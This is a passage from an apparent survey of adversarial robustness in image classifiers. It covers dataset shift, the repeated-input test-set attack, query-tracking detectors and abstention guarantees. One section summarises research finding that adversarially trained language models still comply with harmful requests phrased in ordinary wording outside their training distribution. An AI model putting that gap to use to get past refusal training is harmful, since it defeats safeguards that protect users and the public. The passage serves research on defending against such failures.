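Losses under dataset shift vary widely around their averages. For the main CIFAR-10 group, the loss was 38 points on artistic pictures, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 under fog, but only 8 to 12 under the three kinds of noise. Fog and low contrast both squeeze the pixel values together, roughly the reverse of saturation. If the contrast falls by half, an attack of 8/255 has about the same effect as one of 16/255 on the original picture. Noise leaves the larger differences between pixels mostly intact, and adversarial training already makes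 a network less sensitive to small scattered changes.

Li and colleagues observe that more robust models lose more robust accuracy under dataset shift, and conclude that progress on the original test set brings diminishing returns under shift. This is true in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model they list fell 26 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the weakest fell 18, from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best model kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%, and would still be the better choice of the two.

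### Lost accuracy and lost robustness

A network also makes more mistakes on shifted pictures without any attack, and these mistakes lower its robust accuracy. We can separate out this effect by looking only at the pictures the network classifies correctly before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network below is a WideResNet trained with synthetic pictures, and the ImageNet network is a large vision transformer. Each was the most robust in its group on the original test pictures.

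| | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.2% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 45.8% |
| Robust accuracy | 70.7% | 44.4% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| Robust share of the correctly classified pictures | 76% | 58% | 76% | 51% |

If the CIFAR-10 network had still resisted the attack on 76% of the pictures it got right, its robust accuracy on shifted pictures would have been about 57.7%. Lost clean accuracy therefore accounts for 13 of the 26 points. The other 13 come from pictures that the network still classifies correctly without the attack but now gets wrong under it. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. If we reduce the robust share first and the clean accuracy second, lost clean accuracy accounts for only 10 points.

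For the ImageNet network, lost accuracy accounts for between 17 and 25 of the 36 points. Better recognition of unusual photographs would therefore recover much of the lost robustness on ImageNet, but at most half of it on CIFAR-10.

### Predicting shifted robustness from the original score

The drops in robust accuracy are large but predictable. For each shift, Li and colleagues plotted every model's robust accuracy on the original images against that on the shifted images and fitted a straight line. For most dataset shifts, the line explained more than 90% of the variation between models (an R² above 0.9). Robust accuracy on the original test set is therefore a fairly good guide to which of two models will do better on shifted images, though it greatly overstates how well either will do.

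Among the CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy showed no clear relation to robust accuracy on shifted images, because training for robustness had lowered their clean accuracy by different amounts.

The line fits less well for artistic CIFAR-10 pictures, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and low contrast. For several of these shifts, the fit got worse when Li and colleagues removed the weaker models, most of which they had trained themselves with similar methods. The link is therefore least reliable for the strong published models that people would want to compare.

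One published network did much worse under Gaussian noise than predicted. Its robust accuracy was 60.9% on the original pictures but dropped by 46 percentage points with the noise, compared with an average loss of 9. In the overall ranking, it fell from 22nd to 57th. Three other networks trained with the same method didn't have this problem, so the cause probably lies in that particular training run. Models trained with certain automatic methods of varying the training pictures, such as AutoAugment, had the same weakness more consistently, and Li and colleagues don't know why.

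The largest rise in rank, from 70th to 3rd, was by a network trained with hypersphere embedding. Its robust accuracy under dataset shift was an ordinary 32.4%. It rose because its accuracy under the unforeseen attacks was 46.2%, compared with 27.8% for a PGD-trained network that scored almost the same on the original test. There is no equivalent of AutoAttack for these unforeseen attacks, so part of the advantage may come from attacks that work poorly on this design.

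Under threat shift, where the attack itself changes, robustness to L-infinity attacks of 8/255 predicts robustness to larger L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and colour changes reasonably well. It has almost no relation to robustness against spatial distortions or the stronger of the two perceptual attacks.

### The predicted ceilings

Li and colleagues extended each line to the point where robust accuracy on the original images is 100%. The line's value at that point estimates the best result existing methods could reach under the shift.

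| Models | Ceiling under dataset shift | Ceiling under threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training | 43% | 52% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for dataset shift is easy to check roughly. From the weakest to the best model listed, robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points on the original images and 19.1 on the shifted ones, or about 0.7 points on the shifted images for each point on the originals. Extrapolating from the best model at that rate gives about 65% robust accuracy on the shifted images when robust accuracy on the originals reaches 100%.

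The published ceiling of 66% for CIFAR-10 assumes that a network reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the original pictures, which nobody expects. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. If the relationship between accuracy on original and shifted pictures stays linear, 90% on the originals corresponds to a more realistic ceiling of about 58% on shifted ones. The current record of about 75% corresponds to about 47%.

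It is harder to judge whether the line stays straight, especially for ImageNet, where the best model scored 59.8% and the line must be extended another 40 points. Its slope depends on which models are used to fit it. A line through an older ResNet-50 (32.0% on the original pictures, 9.2% on shifted ones) and the best model reaches 44% on shifted pictures, close to the published ceiling. A line through the small and large versions of one modern design, ConvNeXt with a modified first layer, reaches 54%. Two models are too few for a reliable fit, but the difference suggests that the ImageNet ceiling could easily be wrong by ten points.

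The ceilings for individual shifts vary even more, from nearly 0 to 100%. A classifier that gains ten points on the original test gains only about one on ImageNet pictures with fog. We have no human score for the shifted pictures, some of which are very blurred or foggy, so we can't tell how many of the missing points any classifier could recover.

The ceilings describe existing methods, and a new method could rise above the line. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this with a measure adapted from Taori and colleagues, who had used it for clean accuracy. The adapted measure is a model's actual robust accuracy minus the robust accuracy that the line predicts.

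Under dataset shift, almost none of the methods tested moved a model far from the line that predicts its score on shifted images from its score on the original test. Adding synthetic images raised one network from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original test and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted images, but its distance above the line only grew from 0.3 to 0.7 points. Adding real photographs had the same effect. On ImageNet, a vision transformer was 1.5 points above the line and a ResNet-152 was 1.3 points below it. More data and larger networks therefore help mainly by raising both scores together, as the line predicts.

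Methods designed for shifted images did worse when they left out adversarial training against L-infinity attacks. CARD-Deck, then the top entry on RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions, correctly classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 0.5% with one. One combination of multi-attack training and a general method for dataset shift reached 26.2% robust accuracy on shifted images, below the 30.2% of plain PGD training on the same architecture.

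### Does adversarial training help on unattacked pictures?

Many users care more about new cameras and bad weather than about attackers, so it would be useful if adversarial training also helped with those. It often does help with corrupted images. Li and colleagues cite Kireev and colleagues (2022), who found that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted pictures, to explain a pattern in their own results. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures is a very poor predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise, because noise ruins some networks and barely affects others. Among adversarially trained networks, a straight-line fit to clean accuracy accounts for about 80% of the variation in accuracy under noise.

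The benefit is limited. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network beat an ordinary one only when the noise was strong. Better protection than adversarial training is also available. On the shifted pictures, CARD-Deck's clean accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 76.0% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network. Its lead on the original pictures was only about 3 points.

Training on altered pictures seems to help mainly with similar alterations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes a test that laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs instead of making small pixel changes. Networks fine-tuned on these patterns also handled new shapes, but not new colours. The paper also compared 36 vision models on tests that included corruptions and artistic pictures, and the larger models made fewer new mistakes. The rate of new mistakes fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold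 increase in model size and 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. These figures partly measure the same thing, because the larger models tended to have more training data, but they suggest that scale can help with natural shifts without any adversarial training.

There is less reason to expect L-infinity training to help with natural shifts, because new photographs lie far outside the L-infinity balls around the training images. The training may even do harm if it changes which features a network relies on.

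### When robust features are the wrong ones

In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of water birds have water in the background, and most pictures of land birds have land. A network can score well on these pictures by using the background, and then misclassify a duck in a forest. The background is a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training set but doesn't determine it, and the bird itself is the core feature.

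Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the 2022 analysis found this for L1 and L2 attacks in general, but for L-infinity attacks only when the spurious feature has the larger scale.

The 2026 study examined the conditions more closely, using artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. As a simpler substitute for adversarial training, it trained a linear classifier, used it to attack the training data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. The test data were balanced, so the spurious feature no longer gave information about the label.

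A calculation shows why either outcome is possible. Suppose each feature is a single number with random noise of standard deviation 1. The core feature always points to the right class, while the spurious one does so only in a certain share of training examples. The classifier's weight for each feature is the average product of the label and the feature, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.5 then subtracts 0.5 from both weights.

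| Typical size of core and spurious feature | Share of examples where the spurious feature agrees | Weights before the attack | Weights after the attack | Accuracy on balanced test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 95% | 2.0 and 0.9 | 1.5 and 0.4 | 95% → 97% |
| 1 and 2 | 95% | 1.0 and 1.8 | 0.5 and 1.3 | 55% → 53% |
| 1 and 2 | 70% | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 65% → 70% |

The attack reduces both weights by the same amount, so the smaller one loses a larger share of its value. The classifier therefore relies less on the spurious feature if that feature has the smaller weight. A spurious feature that is easy to read and nearly always right in training has the larger weight, so the attack makes the classifier rely on it more.

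Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a much smaller ε of 0.01. L-infinity attacks improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the training data was moderately biased. When the bias was severe, they improved accuracy if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and reduced it if the spurious feature was easier to separate. L2 attacks did not consistently improve accuracy. Attacking the data at every training step, as adversarial training does, gave similar results.

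All of these experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are. The study therefore shows that L-infinity training needn't increase reliance on spurious features, but we can't use it to predict the effect for a particular collection of photographs. Backgrounds are often large and easy to recognise, which is the less favourable case.

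### The same gap in language models

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models, which generate text, refuse harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this training fails for a reason also seen with images. Models that resist elaborate attacks still comply with some harmful requests in ordinary wording, because that wording is unlike anything in the training set.

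Hu and colleagues divide the problem into two errors. The first is the failure to find the worst change near each training example, which the inner maximum of the min-max objective addresses. The second is the difference between the training examples and the full distribution of requests, which a better search around the same examples can't reduce. Natural language is so varied that a small fixed dataset covers little of it. They also cite the result of Schmidt and colleagues that training for robustness takes more data than training for ordinary accuracy.

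This remedy is similar to using synthetic images on CIFAR-10. A second language model generates many varied requests for each kind of harmful answer, and those requests are used for adversarial training. To search for the inner maximum, the program makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words.

A theorem supports the approach. Let R be the average worst-case loss over the true distribution and R′ the same average over the generated requests. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and η is the average total variation distance between real and generated requests for the same harmful answer, then

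|R − R′| ≤ 2Mη

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With M = 1 and η = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1. As with the bound for synthetic pictures, the distance is hard to measure, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the harmful answers are representative. In the main experiments, these answers came from a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviours, with 16 generated requests for each.

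Hu and colleagues tested two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. The comparison looks fair because they trained every model for the same number of parameter updates and tuned the settings on the older method. But the requests in one of their tests were generated the same way as the training set, so the other results are better evidence that the gap has narrowed.

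## What if the attacker chooses or repeats inputs?

A fixed classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong almost every time if an attacker finds one input it misclassifies and keeps submitting that input. Adversarial training does little to prevent this, and robust accuracy doesn't measure it because robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn starting images. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argued that research on adversarial examples had dealt with the "identical" half of the i.i.d. assumption but neglected the "independent" half. He called for defences against correlated attacks, in which the test inputs depend on one another.

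### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues had described the simplest such attack, the test-set attack, a year earlier. The attacker submits unaltered test images until the classifier gets one wrong. In Goodfellow's version, the attacker then submits that image for every remaining query. A fixed classifier with no random components gives the same wrong answer each time. The attacker has to see the classifier's answers and know the right labels, but needs no gradients or knowledge of machine learning.

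His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an image the classifier gets wrong, and then submits that same image for the remaining 9,950 tries. The classifier is wrong on 9,951 of the 10,000 submissions, an error rate of 99.51%.

We can also calculate the expected error share exactly. Let r be the error rate on ordinary images and m the number of queries. The classifier's answer to query t is right only if it has classified all of the first t images correctly, which has probability (1 − r)^t. Adding these probabilities for t = 1 to m gives the expected number of right answers. Dividing by m and subtracting from 1 gives

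expected error share = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

For r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, this is again 99.51%.

Goodfellow used a simpler formula, (m − 1/r)/m, which replaces the random waiting time for the first mistake with its average, 1/r. The table compares the two formulas for 10,000 queries.

| Error rate r | Average tries to find a mistake | Simple formula | Exact error share |
|---|---|---|---|
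| 2% | 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 98.00% | 98.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | below zero | 4.8% |

The simple formula works well when 1/r is much smaller than m. But Goodfellow also used it to calculate how accurate a classifier must be to keep the error share down to 5%, and got an r of roughly 10^−4, or 0.01%. At that rate the average wait for a mistake is as long as the whole attack, so the formula treats every attacker as finding one at the very end. In fact, about 63% of attackers find one within 10,000 queries, with an average of 58% of their queries left. The exact error share is therefore about 37%.

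Keeping the attacker's expected success rate to 5% requires an r near 10^−5, because the attacker then has only about a 10% chance of finding any mistake and, after finding one, can repeat it for about half of the queries on average. This is ten times stricter than Goodfellow's estimate, which strengthens his argument. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has an error rate of 0.50%, about 500 times too high. For a million queries, r would have to be near 10^−7.

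The attack is less effective when the attacker needs a particular wrong label. Goodfellow suggested dividing r by the number of classes as a rough estimate. In his CIFAR-10 example, this raises the average number of tries from 50 to 500 and lowers the error share to about 95%. In speech recognition, where each possible sentence counts as a class, the attack hardly works.

### How much adversarial training slows the attacker

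An attacker who may also alter the images finds a mistake sooner. An undefended network usually has a robust accuracy of about 0%, so the first starting image is enough. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *OODRobustBench* has 70.7% robust accuracy, so an attack succeeds from 29.3% of starting images. The attacker therefore has to try about 3.4 images on average, between two and three more than against an undefended network. Once an altered image works, the attacker can repeat it and succeed every time.

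These are counts of starting images, not queries. An attacker with black-box access may need many queries to search around each image, while one with white-box access can do the whole search on a private copy of the model, so the first image they submit to the real system already works.

Adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to the plain test-set attack. The same robust model misclassifies 6.8% of unaltered images, so an attacker finds a mistake after about 15 tries, compared with 200 for the best ordinary model.

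Repetition also removes the reason to choose a robust model over an ordinary one. If the attacker can repeat a mistake, both models get almost every attacked input wrong. The robust model then has no advantage under attack to make up for its lower clean accuracy, however common attacks are.

Averaging over random images is still a good practical choice. If the score also took the worst case over starting images, any classifier with a single mistake would get zero, so the score couldn't rank defences.

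### One perturbation for many images

Some kinds of dependence between test inputs do not cause this problem. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single small pattern to natural images makes a network misclassify most of them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that patterns limited to 4% of the image's norm changed the labels of about 80% of images or more. For an image whose largest value is 255, an L-infinity limit of 4% is about 10/255. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that a pattern computed from only 2,000 training images fooled ImageNet models on about half of all images.

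The altered images depend on one another, because they all contain the same pattern. But robust accuracy already covers this attack when the pattern stays within the ball. Let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

max over δ of [average over i of e(xᵢ + δ)] ≤ average over i of [max over δᵢ of e(xᵢ + δᵢ)]

The attacker must use one δ for every image on the left, but may pick a new δᵢ for each image on the right, including the same one every time if that were best. So a network with a true robust accuracy of 74% keeps at least 74% accuracy under any universal perturbation of the same size. A universal perturbation saves the attacker from running a new search on each image, but it can't do more damage than separate searches.

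The inequality holds because each starting image appears once on both sides. An attacker who submits one vulnerable image 10,000 times replaces the average over i with a single term, so the 74% no longer limits the damage.

### When a low average error still deters attackers

Whether an attacker can choose or repeat inputs depends on the system. Goodfellow considered a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and a program identifies the face. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern that makes the program identify the wearer as somebody with access.

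If attackers can test the glasses only by walking up to the door, every failure risks an arrest. Suppose that an organisation sends a new person each time and gives up after the first arrest. Let p be the share of people for whom some pair of glasses works, and q the chance that a failure leads to an arrest. The chance that someone gets in before the first arrest is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With q = 50%, this is 46% if p = 30% but only 2% if p = 1%, so a low average error does deter attackers in this setting.

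A low error rate is much less of an obstacle if attackers can buy the same program and test faces at home, or if glasses designed on another network also work on the target network. With an error rate of p = 1%, they would need to screen about 100 people to find one who can get in reliably. That person also needs the skills for the job, so the low error rate still makes recruitment harder. Goodfellow called this a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

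His other case was a detector of fake images and videos. Suppose 1% of fakes get past it. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload fakes from anonymous accounts at no risk until one gets through, which will take about 100 attempts on average. Many different fakes would do the damage, so it doesn't matter which one gets through. The attacker can then spread that fake widely, and the detector's approval makes it more believable than it would be without a detector. This detector would score 99% on a test of 10,000 random fakes, but that score is a poor measure of the harm the remaining 1% can do.

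### Fewer mistakes or a changing model?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the test-set attack that researchers should reduce ordinary errors first. Every defence they surveyed made some mistakes on unaltered test images, and many made more than an undefended model. They recommended assuming that a defence makes a system less secure if it raises test error. They also wanted researchers to measure errors under random changes that an unskilled attacker might try, such as noise and rotation.

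To show how little skill an attacker may need, they drew a line at a random angle and position across MNIST digits. Against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, this attack needed a median of six queries to find an error. They also collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

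Goodfellow's co-authors on the 2018 paper had suggested that a classifier is easier to attack if it is wrong on a larger volume of the input space. In a separate passage of the paper, Goodfellow replied that volume is usually irrelevant to security. The images that FGSM produces occupy zero volume, but an attacker can find them at once because the method is predictable. It matters more whether mistakes are easy to find and repeat, and whether other models share them.

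In 2019 he added that a lower error rate only delays the attacker, because for any r above zero the error share approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. He also thought that on many tasks the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, is well above 10^−4, because some inputs are truly ambiguous. Gilmer and colleagues cite similar evidence from their own earlier work, in which an attacker could reliably find mistakes in a network whose error rate on an artificial high-dimensional dataset was below 10^−8.

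The Bayes error is the weakest part of this argument. If people can't tell whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, an attacker gains little from a wrong label on it. The rest of the argument holds for attackers with unlimited tries, but a lower error rate still helps against attackers with only a few. An attacker with 100 queries has an 87% chance of finding a mistake when the error rate r is 2%, and a 10% chance when r is 0.1%.

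Randomness only partly solves this problem. If a classifier draws its label from fixed probabilities for each image, it will be wrong at least half of the time on any image whose right label isn't the most likely one, and the attacker can repeat that image. Refusing to answer on doubtful images lowers r, but a fixed rule for refusing still leaves some mistakes that an attacker can repeat. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models must keep changing while they are in use.

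### Memorising inputs and limiting queries

Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model memorises every input and abstains (gives no label) when an input is repeated. The attacker can then use each mistake only once, so for the classifier with a 2% error rate, the expected error share falls from 99.51% to at most 2%. If the system must always answer, it can return a random label for repeated inputs, which cuts a targeted attacker's success on CIFAR-10 to about 10%.

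He didn't propose this for real use. Honest users also repeat inputs, for example when two people check the same legitimate email with a spam filter. An attacker can add slight noise to each copy so that no two match. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, for an error share of 100%. At a 2% error rate, finding that many mistakes means testing about 500,000 ordinary images.

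Limiting queries slows the search. At r = 0.5%, an attacker who may submit 20 images a day needs ten days on average to find a mistake, or about one day with ten accounts. A limit is most useful if something else, such as the model, changes in the meantime. Goodfellow expected a successful defence to combine several parts, including requests for human labels on suspicious inputs. He warned that one part might show no measurable benefit until the others were in place.

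### Detectors that track queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a detector for approximate repeats. Most black-box attacks search for a mistake by submitting many slightly different versions of one image. The detector uses a neural network to measure how similar each new image is to earlier ones, and it flags sequences that are too alike. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the common design, in which the system stores a short summary of every query, compares each new query with the stored summaries, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

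The first detector kept a separate store for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised it for this and for catching only a small share of the queries in an attack. Blacklight uses one store for all users, and the 2023 trade-off paper credits it with cutting the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

Attackers who knew about the defence did better. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) gives its conclusion in its title. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also judged that comparing individual queries is a weak defence against attacks that adapt to the threshold. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight flagged at least 95% of runs of each existing attack, but an attack adapted to it evaded detection. The early success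 rates therefore apply to attackers who didn't know about the detector.

The other difficulty is false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that consecutive stills from a security camera are similar even when there is no attack. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but rejects more of these harmless images.

Similarity detectors are also only partly effective against the test-set attack. While the attacker is looking for a first mistake, the queries are unrelated natural images that resemble normal use, so the detector can't flag them until the attacker starts repeating inputs. If the attacker needs only one success, as with the fake image that passes a fake-image detector and then spreads elsewhere, they may never repeat an input.

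### Models that adapt at test time

Some defences adjust the network or the image each time they classify something, which sounds like the moving target that Goodfellow wanted. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a representative set of them on image classification. None improved significantly on a fixed defence, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that two such methods take two and eight times as long to run as the basic network, and that a method that doesn't adapt to individual images is more robust.

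A defence that adapts to each image doesn't necessarily change over time. If it starts from the same state for every image and uses no randomness, the same image always gets the same answer, so an attacker who finds a mistake can repeat it. The results of Croce, Gowal and colleagues are evidence against these particular defences, but they don't cover a model that changes unpredictably between queries.

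*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its defence, which does use random changes, resisted attacks computed on another model, including AutoAttack. The paper limits its claims to that setting and describes an attacker who designs the attack around the defence as an open challenge. Goodfellow had hoped for a model that changes fast enough to make an attacker's full copy out of date, but none of these evaluations shows that anyone has built one.

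### Guarantees for arbitrary test sets

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a classifier can withstand an attacker who repeats inputs it misclassifies, if it can abstain and sees all the unlabeled test inputs before answering. A fixed rule for abstaining can't do this, because it treats an image the same way whether it appears once or 10,000 times.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for two classes:

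1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another classifier c, from the same family, that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, and repeat step 2 with the rest.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to label the inputs that remain.

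Suppose an attacker fills 99.5% of the test set with copies of one input that h mislabels. The true labelling rule agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on every copy. If that rule belongs to the family, step 2 can always find a classifier at least as suspicious as the true rule, so the algorithm can't stop until it has rejected the copies. For the same reason, at most a share ε of the test inputs can end up with wrong labels. The algorithm still accepts most inputs the attacker didn't choose, because they come from the same distribution as the training examples, which it never rejects.

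The guarantee holds for n training examples and n test inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is a chance of failure, not a change to an image.) The share of wrong labels and the share of honest inputs rejected are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε* is 17% for n = 10,000 and 5.9% for n = 100,000. The attacker may know everything about h and change any number of test inputs in any way, with no L-infinity limit.

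These guarantees are strong but of little direct use for image networks. The VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is typically so large that the bound exceeds 100% for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The proof also assumes that some classifier in the family is always right. If the best one is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and wrongful rejections both stay below 5%. The algorithm also has no fixed limit on how many test inputs it rejects in total, and it may have to reject nearly all of them if the attacker has replaced that many.

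Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment that separates repetition from ordinary dataset shift. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters. One test set mixed new lowercase letters with capitals. For the other, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 out of 256, so a store that checks for exact repeats would miss them all.

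SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides whether to abstain on each image separately, had an error rate of 0.81% with the capitals and 76.78% with the copies. The 76.78% is presumably the error rate on the copies alone, because only half of the second test set came from the attacker and SelectiveNet was wrong on 0.02% of ordinary letters. A much simplified relative of Rejectron learns to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects those that look out of place. It made few errors and few wrongful rejections on either set. The copies were probably easy to recognise as a group because they were nearly identical.

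*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that such guarantees provably require the unlabelled test inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kalai and Kanade that the computational difficulty of achieving them lies between that of learning from perfectly consistent labels and that of learning from arbitrary ones. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for certain mathematically simple families of classifiers. A system could instead refuse a whole suspicious test set, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to rejecting individual inputs when the method has to work for every training distribution.

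### Guarantees for one input at a time

Many systems have to answer each query before the next one arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that their method could still help afterwards, for example in a daily check of the images that a filter had let through. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models the case where the classifier must answer immediately. Honest inputs arrive at random from one distribution, and an attacker may insert any number of others. The classifier is penalized for every wrong label and for every abstention on an honest input, but not for abstaining on the attacker's inputs. It isn't told which inputs are honest.

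Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the guarantees. Their algorithm keeps track of all the classifiers that fit the labels seen so far. It abstains if either answer would leave many possibilities open, and otherwise gives the answer that leaves more. Each mistake then rules out a large part of what remained. If the algorithm knows the distribution of honest inputs, then over T queries

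mistakes ≤ d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected abstentions on honest inputs ≤ 2T/β

where β is a number that the designer chooses. With d = 10 and β = T = 10,000, there are at most 320 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on honest inputs. An attacker who repeats a mistake can't exceed this limit, even by choosing each input in response to earlier answers.

The guarantee depends heavily on feedback. In the main version, the algorithm receives the correct label after every query, so it can correct a mistake before the attacker repeats it. This is realistic in Blanchard and colleagues' example, where a computer predicts the outcome of a step in a program and soon gets the actual result. It is less realistic for a filter that processes millions of images and gets human labels for only a few.

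When the algorithm doesn't know the honest distribution, the tightest results cover only attackers who fix all their inputs in advance. The test-set attacker chooses what to repeat based on the classifier's answers, so these results don't cover it. For attackers who respond to the answers, the bound for a linear classifier with p input numbers contains the factor p⁵. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers, that factor is about 3 × 10^17, far more than the queries any system will receive.
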